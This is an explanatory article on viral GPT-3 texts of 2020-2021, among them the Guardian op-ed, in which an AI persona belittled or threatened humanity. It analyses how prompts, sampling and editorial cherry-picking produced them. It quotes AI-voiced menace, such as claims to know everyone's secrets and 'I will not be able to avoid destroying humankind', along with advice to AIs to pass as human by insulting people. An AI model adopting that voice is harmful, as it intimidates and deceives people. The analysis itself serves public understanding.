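# Viral GPT-3 "interviews" of 2020 and 2021 in which an AI character threatened or belittled humanity

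## What GPT-3 was and how a prompt made it speak as an AI

In 2020 and 2021, a number of writers, programmers and video-makers published essays and interviews in which an artificial intelligence looked down on human beings, sometimes claiming to be superior to them or talking about destroying them. The words came from GPT-3, a language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI had presented in May 2020. The best-known pieces are an opinion article in the British newspaper The Guardian, from September 2020, and a series of online videos in which a synthetic face spoke GPT-3's lines. Whether these texts expressed a machine's own opinion of people depends on what GPT-3 did when somebody typed into it, which was simpler and stranger than giving an interview.

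### A model that continued text

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, adjusting the parameters so that the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. About 60% of the training mix came from web pages crawled between 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI had filtered for quality. Another 22% came from a second collection of web pages, gathered by following links, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from English-language Wikipedia.

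This training did not reward the model for taking on any particular identity. To predict recipes, sermons and forum arguments well, it had to be able to write in the style of each. At this stage it was what people in the field call a base model, one trained to predict text but not trained further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI explains in its API reference that a model given no prompt (the text it is to continue) writes as if from the beginning of a new document. It does not introduce itself, and its first words might belong to a news story or a product listing.

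For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access, used the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested. It contained five sample questions with correct, confident answers, and he added his own questions at the end. Asked for its favourite animal, GPT-3 produced "a dog", because dogs are loyal and friendly. Asked how many eyes a foot has, it produced "two". After several more nonsense questions, including how to sporgle a morgle, Lacker asked whether it understood them, and it produced "I understand these questions." That is a likely next line in a document where every question so far has received a confident answer, so it is no better evidence that GPT-3 understood the questions than "a dog" is evidence that it liked dogs. Lacker warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and he pointed to another user, Nick Cammarata,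 whose prompt did handle nonsense questions.

GPT-3 was no more reliable when it described itself. Miguel Grinberg, in Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), pasted in the opening of the Wikipedia article about the model and had it write two more paragraphs. They read like an encyclopedia, but they described an architecture with an encoder and a decoder, and a training set of "over 1 billion words". GPT-3 has no encoder, and it was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training text ended in 2019, before OpenAI announced the model, so the text contained no description of GPT-3, and the model produced details typical of other systems instead.

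### Who could use it, and how

Nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-3. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened an API, which let a customer's program send text to the company's computers and get text back. OpenAI called the interface "text in, text out" and described the returned text, the completion, as an attempt to match the pattern of the prompt. Access began as a private beta for people who applied. OpenAI said it kept the model on its own machines because the income would pay for research, few customers could afford to run something so large, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. It also reviewed applications built on the model before they went live, and gave the most scrutiny to open-ended ones that would let anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

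A news article from that summer, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected people. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by 22 September, when it licensed the technology to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). It kept a waitlist until 18 November 2021, when it let developers in supported countries sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021). So for nearly the whole period in which the hostile interviews circulated, most readers who doubted one could not check it by running the prompt in GPT-3 themselves.

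People with access mostly used GPT-3 through the Playground, a web page with one large text box and a column of settings. In Grinberg's walk-through, the user types some text and presses a "Submit" button, and the continuation appears directly below in the same box. Pressing the button again extends the text. The Playground showed the user's text in bold, but copying it elsewhere as plain text removed the bold. The user could also delete or retype anything in the box, including GPT-3's output, before pressing the button again.

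### One exchange, step by step

A user who wants to interview an AI first types a line saying that what follows is a conversation between a person and an artificial intelligence. She then types the label "Human:" on a new line, followed by a question, such as what the AI thinks of people. On the line below, she types "AI:", leaves the rest of the line empty, and submits the text.

The model receives a single piece of text that ends with a colon. In plays, printed interviews and chat logs, a name and a colon at the start of a line come before that speaker's words, so the probable continuation here is a reply by the AI in the scene. The label determines only whose lines the model writes. The scene-setting line, together with everything people have written about such figures, determines what those lines are like. Twilio's guide has a much simpler example of a label's effect. Grinberg typed "foo",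 a dummy name that programmers use in examples, hoping for more names of the kind, but GPT-3 produced something else. When he put "var:" in front of "foo" and again at the start of the next line, it supplied the names.

Conversations usually continue, so after the AI's answer the most likely next text was the label "Human:", followed by a new question and another reply from the AI. Unless the user prevented it, GPT-3 would write the interviewer's questions as well as the AI's answers. As *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) notes, a user who wanted it to play only one role had to add a delimiter to keep it from writing the other speaker's lines. The Playground called this a stop sequence. The user entered "Human:" in the settings, and generation ended as soon as the model produced that string.

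When the user types her second question, the Playground sends the scene-setting line, the first question, the first reply, the second question and a fresh "AI:" at the end, all as one new prompt. Grinberg reproduced this in a few lines of Python that form each new prompt by adding the label, the answer and the next label to the old one. He had to write that step himself because the web page accumulated the text and the API did not. The model did not change during the conversation. Frank Chen, explaining GPT-3 on a podcast of the investment firm a16z, said that examples placed in a prompt likewise prime the model without changing its weights, or parameters.

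The AI character therefore existed only in the transcript. If its first reply contained a sneer, GPT-3 generated the second reply from text that included that sneer, so the character was likely to sneer again. A user could change the character's past by deleting the sneer, or by typing one of her own under the label "AI:", because the model had no other record of the character. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, and an interview that outgrew it had to drop some of its earlier lines.

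### OpenAI's friendly chat prompt

The Playground came with ready-made prompts, which OpenAI called presets, so users did not have to invent a scene themselves. Merzmensch's *GPT-3*, an article written soon after the launch, lists "Chat" among the presets and mentions that it described the AI as "helpful" and "very friendly". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints a fuller prompt, which introduces a conversation with an AI assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". The paper presents the prompt as a realistic illustration of what customers sent to GPT-3 and does not call it a preset. The same sentences appear in the published code of a hobby project, *A robot who can talk with you and answer to all questions*. They match Merzmensch's description closely enough to treat them as the preset's wording,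 though none of the three sources is OpenAI's own page for it.

Both full versions continue with a short sample exchange. The human says hello and asks who the other speaker is, and the reply, labeled "AI:", is "I am an AI created by OpenAI. How can I help you today?" A person wrote that reply, so in a chat that began this way, the speaker was identified as an AI made by OpenAI before GPT-3 had generated any text.

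Merzmensch then changed "helpful" and "very friendly" in the prompt to "brutal, stupid and very unfriendly". The tone of the whole dialogue changed too, and Merzmensch compared the new character to Marvin the Paranoid Android, the sulking robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. This was one demonstration, with no count of how often the model stayed in character, but it took only a few adjectives, with no retraining and no special access beyond the beta. Ouyang and colleagues list similar chat prompts alongside the AI assistant, including ones for a sarcastic chatbot named Marv who answers reluctantly, an enlightened Buddha, and a man called Steven who likes Netflix and has not left home for two weeks. GPT-3 could continue any of these transcripts. If a user named the speaker "AI" and gave no adjectives, the model filled in the character from what people had written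 about intelligent machines.

### Why the same prompt gave different replies

GPT-3 did not compose a reply and then print it. For each position in the text it worked out a score for every token in its vocabulary, some 50,000 of them, and turned the scores into probabilities. One token was then drawn at random according to those probabilities and added to the text, and the calculation started again for the next position. Drawing tokens in this way is called sampling. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

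p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens and makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T).

Suppose the AI character has written "I find human beings" and only two words could come next, "fascinating" with a score of 2 and "pathetic" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39 and 1, so "fascinating" has a probability of about 88% and "pathetic" about 12%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles both scores before the exponential is taken, which gives about 54.6 and 1, or probabilities of about 98% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "fascinating" approaches 100%. Higher temperatures bring the two probabilities closer together. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *The Relationship between Best of, Temperature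 and Top P* that temperature "flattens" the distribution.

People tended to set the temperature high for conversation. Grinberg used 0.9 for his chatbot because he wanted it to be fun to talk to, and the hobby project's code has the same value. At 0.9, the two words in the example have probabilities of about 90% and 10%.

A 10% or 12% chance of the less likely word matters because a reply contains many such draws. If twenty words in a row each offered the same choice at T = 1, GPT-3 would pick the more likely word all twenty times in only about 8% of cases. At T = 0.5 the figure would be about 70%. Each draw also changes what follows it. Once "pathetic" is in the text, the sentences that fit best explain why human beings are pathetic, and the completion can end up very different from the one that began with "fascinating". Grinberg found a harmless example of a less likely word being chosen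 when he asked GPT-3 for a simple explanation of the word "book". A Playground option that displayed the probabilities showed that GPT-3 had at one point written "written" although "pages" was more probable.

Two people using the same prompt could honestly report quite different AIs, and one person could generate ten replies and publish the one she liked best. Sonal Chokshi, who hosted the a16z podcast, was already warning listeners that the GPT-3 examples circulating were all cherry-picked.

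The Playground also had a setting named "Best Of", which made GPT-3 generate several completions and automatically selected one to show the user. Grinberg said he had found no good use for it because he could not tell how the system decided which was best. According to OpenAI's reference pages, the setting selects the completion with the highest log probability per token. The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely. In the example at T = 1, "fascinating" has a log probability of about −0.13 and "pathetic" about −2.13. The forum contributor disputed "per token" and maintained that the system adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the completion. That would favor short replies, because each further token can only lower the total.

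On either account, "best" meant the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability, whether or not it was true or interesting. If anything, the setting would have favoured unsurprising replies. Anyone looking for a quotable threat wanted a surprising one and had to choose it by hand.

### Base models and trained assistants

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI saw it as a defect that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token on a web page, rather than to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To fix this, they trained it further. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used the predicted rankings as a reward to train the language model to produce higher-ranked outputs.

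The contractors preferred the resulting system, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons between models of the same size. Their instructions for the final evaluations defined harmless output partly as output without abusive or threatening language. InstructGPT's improvement in this respect was more modest than the 85% figure might suggest. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text.

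Today's assistants have had far more training of this kind, which teaches them to keep the character of the assistant across conversations. They can still play another part when a user asks. GPT-3 had no such default character and spoke as whoever the prompt described.

The two kinds of model overlapped in time. When OpenAI dropped the API's waitlist in November 2021, it listed a series of "Instruct" models among the past year's improvements. A 2021 interview credited to "GPT-3" may therefore have come from a version with some of this further training, unless its maker recorded which model they selected.

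## Essays in which GPT-3 belittled humans or claimed power over them

A reader who sees only a few quoted lines can easily confuse contempt for people, boasts about power and threats to use it. To threaten someone, a speaker has to announce harm it will do, or will do unless it gets its way. In three pieces from 2020 and 2021, GPT-3 wrote in the voice of an AI. One is a joke at humanity's expense, and another is a mild philosophical pose. Only the third, which an art journal published in December 2021, comes near a threat, but its speaker never says it will hurt anyone.

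### Sabeti's AI columnist

On 31 July 2020 Arram Sabeti, who had early access to GPT-3 and had been posting its output on his blog, published *Are Humans Intelligent?*, subtitled "A Salty AI Op-Ed". He explained that, with so many people debating whether computers could be intelligent, he thought it only fair to ask an AI.

He typed a three-sentence description of an essay, not a question, and worded it as if the essay already existed. In his description, the author was "an Artificial Intelligence", and the subject was how doubtful it is that humans, with their "messy biological processes", do anything that deserves to be called thinking. The essay also explored whether humans have conscious experiences, given the limits of their brains, and was full of "dry humor and insightful analogies". Below the description are a title, the byline "by an AI", and the essay.

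The prompt had therefore specified the essay's speaker, verdict, main topics and tone. Sabeti called the result "surprisingly sarcastic and biting", but his prompt had called for sarcasm.

GPT-3 did write the jokes, and some of them are good. The columnist defines intelligence as "whatever humans do", then says that humans have believed in a flat Earth, phrenology and homeopathy, and that they mostly sat around doing nothing for all but the last 5,000 of their roughly 200,000 years. The columnist concludes that intelligence is the ability to do nothing, so an AI that can do nothing as well as a human is as intelligent as one. In fact, people spent those 195,000 years hunting, making tools and settling most of the planet. But the passage is still funny because the insult follows logically from a definition that sounded like a compliment.

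The essay's argument does not stay coherent for long. It describes the brain as "the worst computer in the known universe", which forms hypotheses by trading playground insults with the mouth about who looks fat in those pants. It calls consciousness a terrible accident because consciousness lets humans feel pain, anxiety and fear. The essay then lists slavery, genocide, witch hunts and religious wars, and for a few lines it is not funny. The conclusion claims that "the mind is a prison", which the essay has not argued for earlier. This roughly fits Sabeti's description of GPT-3 in *The Generative Age*, a later essay on his blog, as generally coherent for only a paragraph or two.

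The column ends by advising any AI that may be reading on how to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person in a written conversation that it is human. The columnist says the AI should tell humans things they agree with, but also insult them and make them angry. This is the punchline to several paragraphs about people yelling at each other, and the joke is that humans are so quarrelsome that a rude machine will pass for one of them. The advice might sound like plotting if quoted alone, but the columnist announces no plan to harm anyone and suggests nothing worse than passing as human.

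Sabeti disclosed more than many people who posted GPT-3's writing. He printed the prompt, told readers that he had picked the best responses, and said that GPT-3 had written everything after the prompt. He did not say how many responses he had rejected, how long each one was, or whether he had cut anything. He also did not describe how he assembled the essay, but the plural "responses" suggests that he did it in stages, choosing as he went.

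He was more specific about a comic short story in the style of the novelist Terry Pratchett, which he posted after the op-ed. According to Sabeti's post about it, he wrote a script that had GPT-3 generate twelve continuations at a time, each a few lines long. When he picked one, the script added it to the text and GPT-3 generated more. If he liked none of the twelve, he asked for another set. Towards the end he went through 60 to 120 suggestions for each decision, mainly because he wanted the story to go in a particular direction.

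He may not have had the script when he made the op-ed. Still, a patient editor can shape a text a great deal without writing any of it. If she chooses among twelve options at each of ten steps, she reads only 120 passages, but the finished text is one of 12^10, or about 62 billion, possible texts. Sabeti knew that such selection made a difference, and when he wanted to compare four prompts fairly, he published the results without cherry-picking.

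There is little evidence of how widely the op-ed spread. The general-interest blog (Roughly) Daily reposted its first three paragraphs in *I am so clever that sometimes I don't understand a single word*. The post credited Sabeti and mentioned that he had given GPT-3 "a prompt", but it left out the wording and introduced its next item with a joke about hailing "our new robot overlords". Anyone who read only that version would have seen an AI express contempt for humanity, with no sign that a person had asked for it. Neither blog gives readership figures.

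### The replies to the philosophers

That same summer Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, asked nine of them for short comments on GPT-3 and published these in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues). Readers then used GPT-3 to write replies, and the site added extracts from four of the replies to the bottom of the page. According to an introductory note, a human user prompted GPT-3 for each reply, usually a few times, and posted the best result.

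Only one of the four came from Raphaël Millière, a philosopher of cognitive science at Columbia University. The site credits the other three to users of the technology forum Hacker News. It lists Millière's as "via Raphaël Millière on Twitter", which could mean that he only passed it on. But in *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Millière wrote that he had used an online service based on GPT-3 to produce a philosophical essay about GPT-3. The generated essay is very probably the reply, although he does not mention Daily Nous. He had also prompted GPT-3 to write an earlier essay on whether AI can be conscious, which Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh discussed in her contribution to the symposium.

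Daily Nous does not give the prompt for Millière's reply. Millière said that his essay took minimal effort, "involving some cherry-picking over several trials", and that colleagues thought it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate. He did not mention any edits. Daily Nous printed only three sentences of the essay and linked to the rest.

In those three sentences, the speaker says that "human philosophers" often wrongly assume that all intelligent behaviour is a form of reasoning. The speaker calls this an easy mistake to make, because reasoning is at the core of most intelligent behaviour, but adds that other mechanisms can produce it too. The extract threatens nobody, and its condescension comes almost entirely from the word "human", without which it would read like one academic correcting another in a seminar. The point is also respectable. David Chalmers, a philosopher at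 New York University, had written in the symposium that GPT-3 suggested "a potential mindless path" to general intelligence.

The other three replies differ so much in character that they are hard to read as one author's views. In one, the speaker is a "cold, calculating machine" that feels nothing, enjoys nothing, and is responding only "to defend my honor". According to its prompt, "the model itself has written a rebuttal" to commenters who thought GPT-3 was conscious, so a denial was the natural continuation. Even so, another completion of the same prompt congratulated the commenters on being right that the model was sentient, and a third kept repeating that it was a neural network. In another of the Daily Nous replies, GPT-3 interviews itself about why it discusses philosophy and arrives at the answer "what else am I going to write about?"

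The remaining reply reads differently in full than in the extract Daily Nous printed. In the extract, the speaker is reading "the paper" when a strange feeling comes over it, because the paper describes its own thought process. It wonders whether it is more than a very advanced thinking machine, then dismisses the idea. On a page of essays about GPT-3, this looks like the model's reaction to what the philosophers had written about it. The full text, which a GitHub user preserved (sidedwards, in *GPT-3 on philosophers*), is a short story that closes with the words "The End". The paper in it is a fictional one by a researcher at MIT. The narrator finds it through a footnote to another fictional paper, in which a Google team explains what went wrong with its abandoned project to build GPT-1 and GPT-2 (OpenAI built the real ones). The narrator goes on to claim that it has proved humans have no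 free will, which is the story's one moment of superiority, but it harms no one except itself. After making the claim, it despairs, stops eating and sleeping, recovers its appetite, shuts down most of its own mind and ends up alone with a radio.

Chalmers added another example in the comments. A reader had asked him whether GPT-3's number of parameters was any reason to think it conscious, and he gave the questions to GPT-3 "until it produced answers I could endorse", which took two or three attempts. Nobody else on the page reports both how many attempts they made and how they chose among the results. The answers he kept are cautious and rather academic: GPT-3 might be conscious, nobody knows yet, and the number of parameters is a poor reason to believe it. Chalmers got careful answers by choosing ones he agreed with, much as Sabeti got witty text by asking for dry humour.

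In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a simpler example of how a prompt determines the speaker's opinions. GPT-3 would praise science if the prompt introduced the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, and disparage it if the speaker was Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge set up a mock interview with the late Terry Pratchett, but GPT-3 produced a frightened character who begged for help. Shevlin felt a twinge of obligation to comfort it, although he knew nobody was there. He also warned that the dramatic outputs people shared online were "subject to obvious selection effects".

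### "I know everything about everyone"

*Secrets and Machines* (2021), published by e-flux, is much darker. The Critical Computation Bureau commissioned the writers Ethan Plaue and William Morgan to have GPT-3 contribute to a conversation on themes from a December 2020 symposium about colonialism and artificial intelligence. The text prints what GPT-3 wrote, followed by an essay from each writer and a reply from each to the other. Plaue and Morgan listed GPT-3 as the third author.

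The prompt was two questions: "As an AI, what am I hiding? What must I keep silent?" Because they are in the first person, GPT-3 had to continue as the speaker, an AI that was hiding something and was under some compulsion not to talk. An AI with nothing to hide would have fit the prompt poorly. But the questions contain no contempt for humans and no claim to power, so GPT-3 contributed more of the attitude here than it did for Sabeti.

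The speaker begins by denying that it is a demon, although nobody had suggested that it was. It says it comes from the energy and information of the Earth's core, and that this makes it more powerful than any other AI. It also claims to know everything about everyone on the planet, including their lies and fears. If some fact is not available at once, it says, "it is only a matter of time until I retrieve it for myself". Retrieving information is the only thing it says it will do to anybody.

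The most menacing passage comes next. The speaker suggests that perhaps you still want to believe in a world where secrecy has meaning, then describes that world in fourteen clauses beginning with "where", half of them beginning "where no one". In such a world no one could weaponise your innermost fears, or know exactly how much pain or pleasure it would take to control you completely. This implies that in the real world somebody does know, and since the speaker has just claimed to know everything, the reader can infer that it means itself. But it never says so, and only lists harms that "no one" commits in an imaginary world. The repetition may owe as much to the way GPT-3 worked as to rhetoric, because after five or six clauses that begin alike, another one is a very probable continuation.

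The speaker then becomes less menacing. It says that a world of secrets cannot exist, then immediately says that it does. Although it has seen and recorded everything, it has "more questions than answers", more fears than hopes, and more holes than patches. God hides things even from the AI. By the last paragraph the speaker is no longer an AI. It refers to "our minds", and to "us" as puppets and playthings, easy targets after billions of years of evolution. The killer in this text is God, who needs people for sustenance, and the speaker counts itself among the victims.

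The piece starts as a boast, gradually turns into intimidation, and ends as a horror story about religion. Someone who quoted only the first half could present it as a machine threatening mankind without misquoting it.

Plaue writes that he had read the Guardian's GPT-3 op-ed and, like its editors, started by giving the model commands. He did not realise that the interface had one mode for following instructions and another for continuing text, and that he was in the second. When he told GPT-3 to write an academic essay on one topic, it would produce similar commands on other topics. He then gave it lines from the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson and from the Bureau's manifesto, and wrote the openings of essays for it to finish. He says he frequently refined the prompt and tried again because he did not like the direction a text took. Often GPT-3 put quotation marks around his opening and turned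 it into a line of dialogue in a short story.

Plaue and Morgan describe how they searched for a prompt, but they do not say how many completions they made once they had settled on the two questions, or whether they edited or shortened the one they published. They also do not indicate how many people read it. Plaue concluded from the trial and error that the user's opening limits what the AI can say, and that a caustic user will get a caustic reply.

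He was correspondingly sceptical of the boasts. The declarations of almost divine power felt to him like "false advertising" for a commercial product, and he suspected that both alarm and excitement about GPT-3 gave OpenAI free publicity. Morgan was more willing to entertain the claims. He theorised from the text that an AI that knew every petty secret would free people to face a deeper kind of mystery, and he wondered whether GPT-3 might be its prophet. He also asked what would follow if GPT-3 were lying about its omniscience. But GPT-3 was not in a position to lie about that, because it had no view of the facts. It had received two questions as text, and it had no cameras, microphones or drones.

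### Does Frankfurt's account of bullshit fit?

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who care about the truth because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who want to persuade and don't care whether what they say is true. A bullshitter may tell the truth when it suits him. Millière applied this distinction to GPT-3 in his Nautilus essay of 9 September 2020, calling it "an artificial bullshit engine". Vallor had already called its output bullshit in the Daily Nous symposium, comparing GPT-3 to a job candidate who gets past the first interview by repeating phrases from the chief executive's memoir.

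Millière conceded that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit fits GPT-3 imperfectly, because Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to persuade, while GPT-3 has no intention to deceive or convince anybody. They share an indifference to truth. Dice are just as indifferent, but Millière in effect argued that GPT-3's sentences resemble human speech closely enough to affect readers as bullshit does, whatever lies behind them. He was thinking mainly of comment sections and news articles, where readers assume that somebody means what is written.

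The charge of bullshitting doesn't fit Sabeti's op-ed well. The claim that humans did nothing for 195,000 years is satirical exaggeration, which readers are not meant to believe. Millière noted that GPT-3 did best at creative fiction, where accuracy matters less. The charge doesn't fit the story about the despairing computer well either, at least until Daily Nous printed part of it as a reply. It fits Millière's own extract better, because the extract reads as a sincere philosophical assertion. The assertion sounds true and may be true, but its truth was not why GPT-3 wrote it. Vallor made a similar complaint about his earlier essay on AI consciousness, in which GPT-3 reversed its position every few sentences.

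The e-flux text fits best, because its speaker contradicts itself without seeming to notice, whereas a liar would have kept the story consistent. The speaker claims to know everything and then to understand almost nothing, and says that a world of secrets cannot be real and then that it is.

However, a published text's regard for truth, and any intention to persuade, depended partly on the person who selected it. GPT-3 had no more regard for truth when it answered questions from Chalmers's reader than when it wrote about the Earth's core. But Chalmers cared about truth, and over two or three attempts he discarded what he could not endorse.

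Frankfurt's distinction also doesn't explain why the speaker in e-flux is so sinister. A writer with no regard for truth can flatter people as easily as frighten them. The "cold, calculating machine" on Daily Nous was also GPT-3's invention, but it only defended its honour. Some of the difference lies in the prompts, since the Daily Nous prompt was a request for a rebuttal and the e-flux prompt was a question to an AI about what it was hiding.

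## The Guardian op-ed of September 2020

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" and named GPT-3 as its author. The piece was meant to be reassuring. Its speaker, an artificial intelligence, says it has no desire to wipe out humans, but soon afterwards says it will not be able to avoid destroying them. *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reported that readers had shared the piece more than 46,000 times within three days.

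### The prompt and the eight drafts

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, told Tobitt that she got the idea for the op-ed from a bedtime story written by an AI. She worked with Liam Porr, a computer science undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley. Porr had earlier posted an article written by GPT-3 on his blog to show that the model could fool people, and the article had reached the top of Hacker News.

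The Guardian's prompt gave GPT-3 an opening written in the AI's voice. The speaker introduces itself as "Artificial Intelligence", says that many people think it is a threat to humanity, and cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race". It then promises that AI will not destroy humans, and adds "Believe me." The prompt also asked for an op-ed of around 500 words, in simple and concise language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI.

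*How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, a study of the op-ed by the argumentation theorists Hinton and Wagemans, gives the fullest text of the prompt. Their version also includes the arguments that AI makes lives easier and safer, and that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people. The editors' note at the bottom of the op-ed, as Fox News quoted it, stops before those sentences. The sources also disagree about who wrote the prompt. Fox News credits the Guardian and says that Porr fed it in, while Hinton and Wagemans credit the newspaper's staff and Porr together.

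They also print the AI's opening before the request, while the note described the request first. The order could matter because GPT-3 continues the text it is given. If the opening came last, GPT-3 had to continue from "Believe me" as an AI pleading its case. If the request came last, it had to continue from a brief to a writer, and the result might be an essay or another brief. Ethan Plaue had this problem with his e-flux piece, when he told GPT-3 to write an academic essay and got more commands.

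Porr generated eight drafts because GPT-3's quality varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. In their note, the editors wrote that they had picked the best parts of each draft, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in some places. Porr later told Laura Smith of California Magazine that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim", because the editors had spliced the best outputs. The editors did not mention any rewriting in their note, and neither did Porr.

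People wrote some of the published words. A passage of about 30 words, from Hawking's warning to "Believe me", also appears in the prompt. Either GPT-3 repeated it or the editors put it back in.

TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* puts the op-ed at a little over 1,100 words and estimates that the editors chose them from 4,000, or eight drafts of 500 words each. On those figures, they kept about 28% of what GPT-3 wrote. This estimate is rough because the drafts did not keep to the word limit, as Hinton and Wagemans learned from a follow-up article in which the Guardian's editors described their work. The editors kept about 14% if the drafts averaged 1,000 words and about 46% if they averaged 300. GPT-3 unsurprisingly missed the target, since "around 500 words" was just more text for it to continue.

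According to the same follow-up, some drafts contained random lists of the kind found on the internet. The editors reproduced one draft in full, and Hinton and Wagemans thought it clearly could not have passed for a normal opinion piece that happened to be by an AI. That weakens the editors' claim that they could have run one of the essays whole, although one poor draft does not prove that the other seven were as bad. Robert Dale (2020), in *GPT-3: What's it good for?*, noted in December that the newspaper had still not published all eight essays. He wrote that the editors' claim sounded "more than just a little disingenuous" to anyone who had seen a pile of rejected GPT-3 outputs.

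Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020) tried to find where the editors had joined separate drafts, using only the published text. It compared letter frequencies in neighbouring stretches of the op-ed, on the theory that separate GPT-3 texts have different statistics. It found two large jumps, both at points where the train of thought changes. However, a single writer who changes the subject would also change the mix of letters. And if the editors used parts of all eight drafts, there must be at least seven joins, so the method missed most of them. Mind Matters belongs to an institute that promotes belief in human exceptionalism, and its article credits the editors with all of the op-ed's logic, but two jumps in letter frequency are not enough evidence for that claim.

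### "I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind"

The best-known passage comes about 200 words into the piece. Sky News Australia's *AI attempts to ease fear of robots* (2020) quotes its sentences in order. The speaker calls eradicating humanity a "useless" endeavour, then says that if its creators gave it this task, as it suspects they would, it would do everything it could to fend off any attempt at destruction. It says it would happily sacrifice its existence for humankind, which it calls "a logically derived truth". It then says, "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind."

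The reason given in the next sentence is that humans will program the AI to pursue "misguided human goals" and that humans make mistakes that may cause it to inflict casualties.

This goes further than the essays by Sabeti and by Plaue and Morgan, whose speakers never say they will hurt anyone. But the reason given for the line shows that the speaker is predicting an accident. It does not want the outcome, gains nothing from it and makes no demands. It blames the people who will choose its goals, as it did a few sentences earlier when it suspected its creators of planning to have humanity eradicated. People who worry about AI often make a similar point, that a machine could do great harm by faithfully pursuing a badly chosen goal.

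The reasoning is still poor. Mistakes that "may" cause casualties support only the conclusion that some people might die. The speaker drops the "may" and replaces casualties with the whole species to conclude that the AI is bound to destroy everyone.

The line also contradicts what the speaker has just said about fending off destruction. Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* attributes the contradiction to the training data, saying that GPT-3 learned from people who disagree about AI, so its essay reads like a catalogue of their views. The editing could also explain it, since an editor may have combined sentences from two drafts that were each consistent but contradicted each other. Without the drafts there is no way to choose between these explanations, and both may be right. The editors cut most of the rest but decided to keep this line.

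In the op-ed's most contemptuous passage, the speaker makes no threat but tells humans to go on "hating and fighting each other" while it sits in the background, and remarks that there is enough blood and gore to satisfy its curiosity. Robitzki, in *Major Newspaper Publishes Op-Ed Written by GPT-3*, was struck by how many of the talking points mentioned violence and gore, given that the assignment was to reassure people.

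### How a denial brought in the threat

Porr told Tobitt that GPT-3 finds the strings of words that most often go with the prompt and has no opinion. He said a prompt about liberal politics would probably produce text about high taxes. Taxes come up in that subject whether the writer is for or against them. In the same way, a prompt about whether AI will destroy humanity is likely to produce text about destroying humanity, whichever side the text takes.

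The AI's opening in the prompt is seven short sentences long, and three of them name a danger: a threat to humanity, the end of the human race, and the destruction of humans. The last is a reassurance only because of the word "not". GPT-3 then had to keep mentioning the danger to argue against it, because a writer usually has to describe a fear to dispel it. Since GPT-3 generated each sentence from all the text before it, every denial, such as "I have no desire to wipe out humans", put the danger back into the text and kept it as the subject.

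Models like GPT-3 also handled negation poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested GPT-3 at four sizes, including the full-size model, on nine sets of questions, each with original and negated instructions. One version might ask for the appropriate ending to a sentence and the other for an inappropriate ending. The larger models did better with the original instructions and worse with the negated ones, so the average stayed at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it treated the two instructions as identical. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that on most tests of negation GPT-3 did no better than a model with 125 million parameters, and that further training to follow instructions helped.

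Those experiments tested instructions and short reasoning problems, so they do not prove that GPT-3 lost track of the "not" in the Guardian's prompt. Most of the published op-ed argues its assigned side, although the editors' choices may partly explain this.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) later tested nine openly available models, some with no training as assistants, on prompts that stated a topic and then told the model not to mention a particular word. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. Because the instruction was present in both cases, the comparison cannot separate the effect of "do not mention" from the effect of having just read the word. Either effect would be enough to make words named in the op-ed's prompt more likely to appear in the op-ed.

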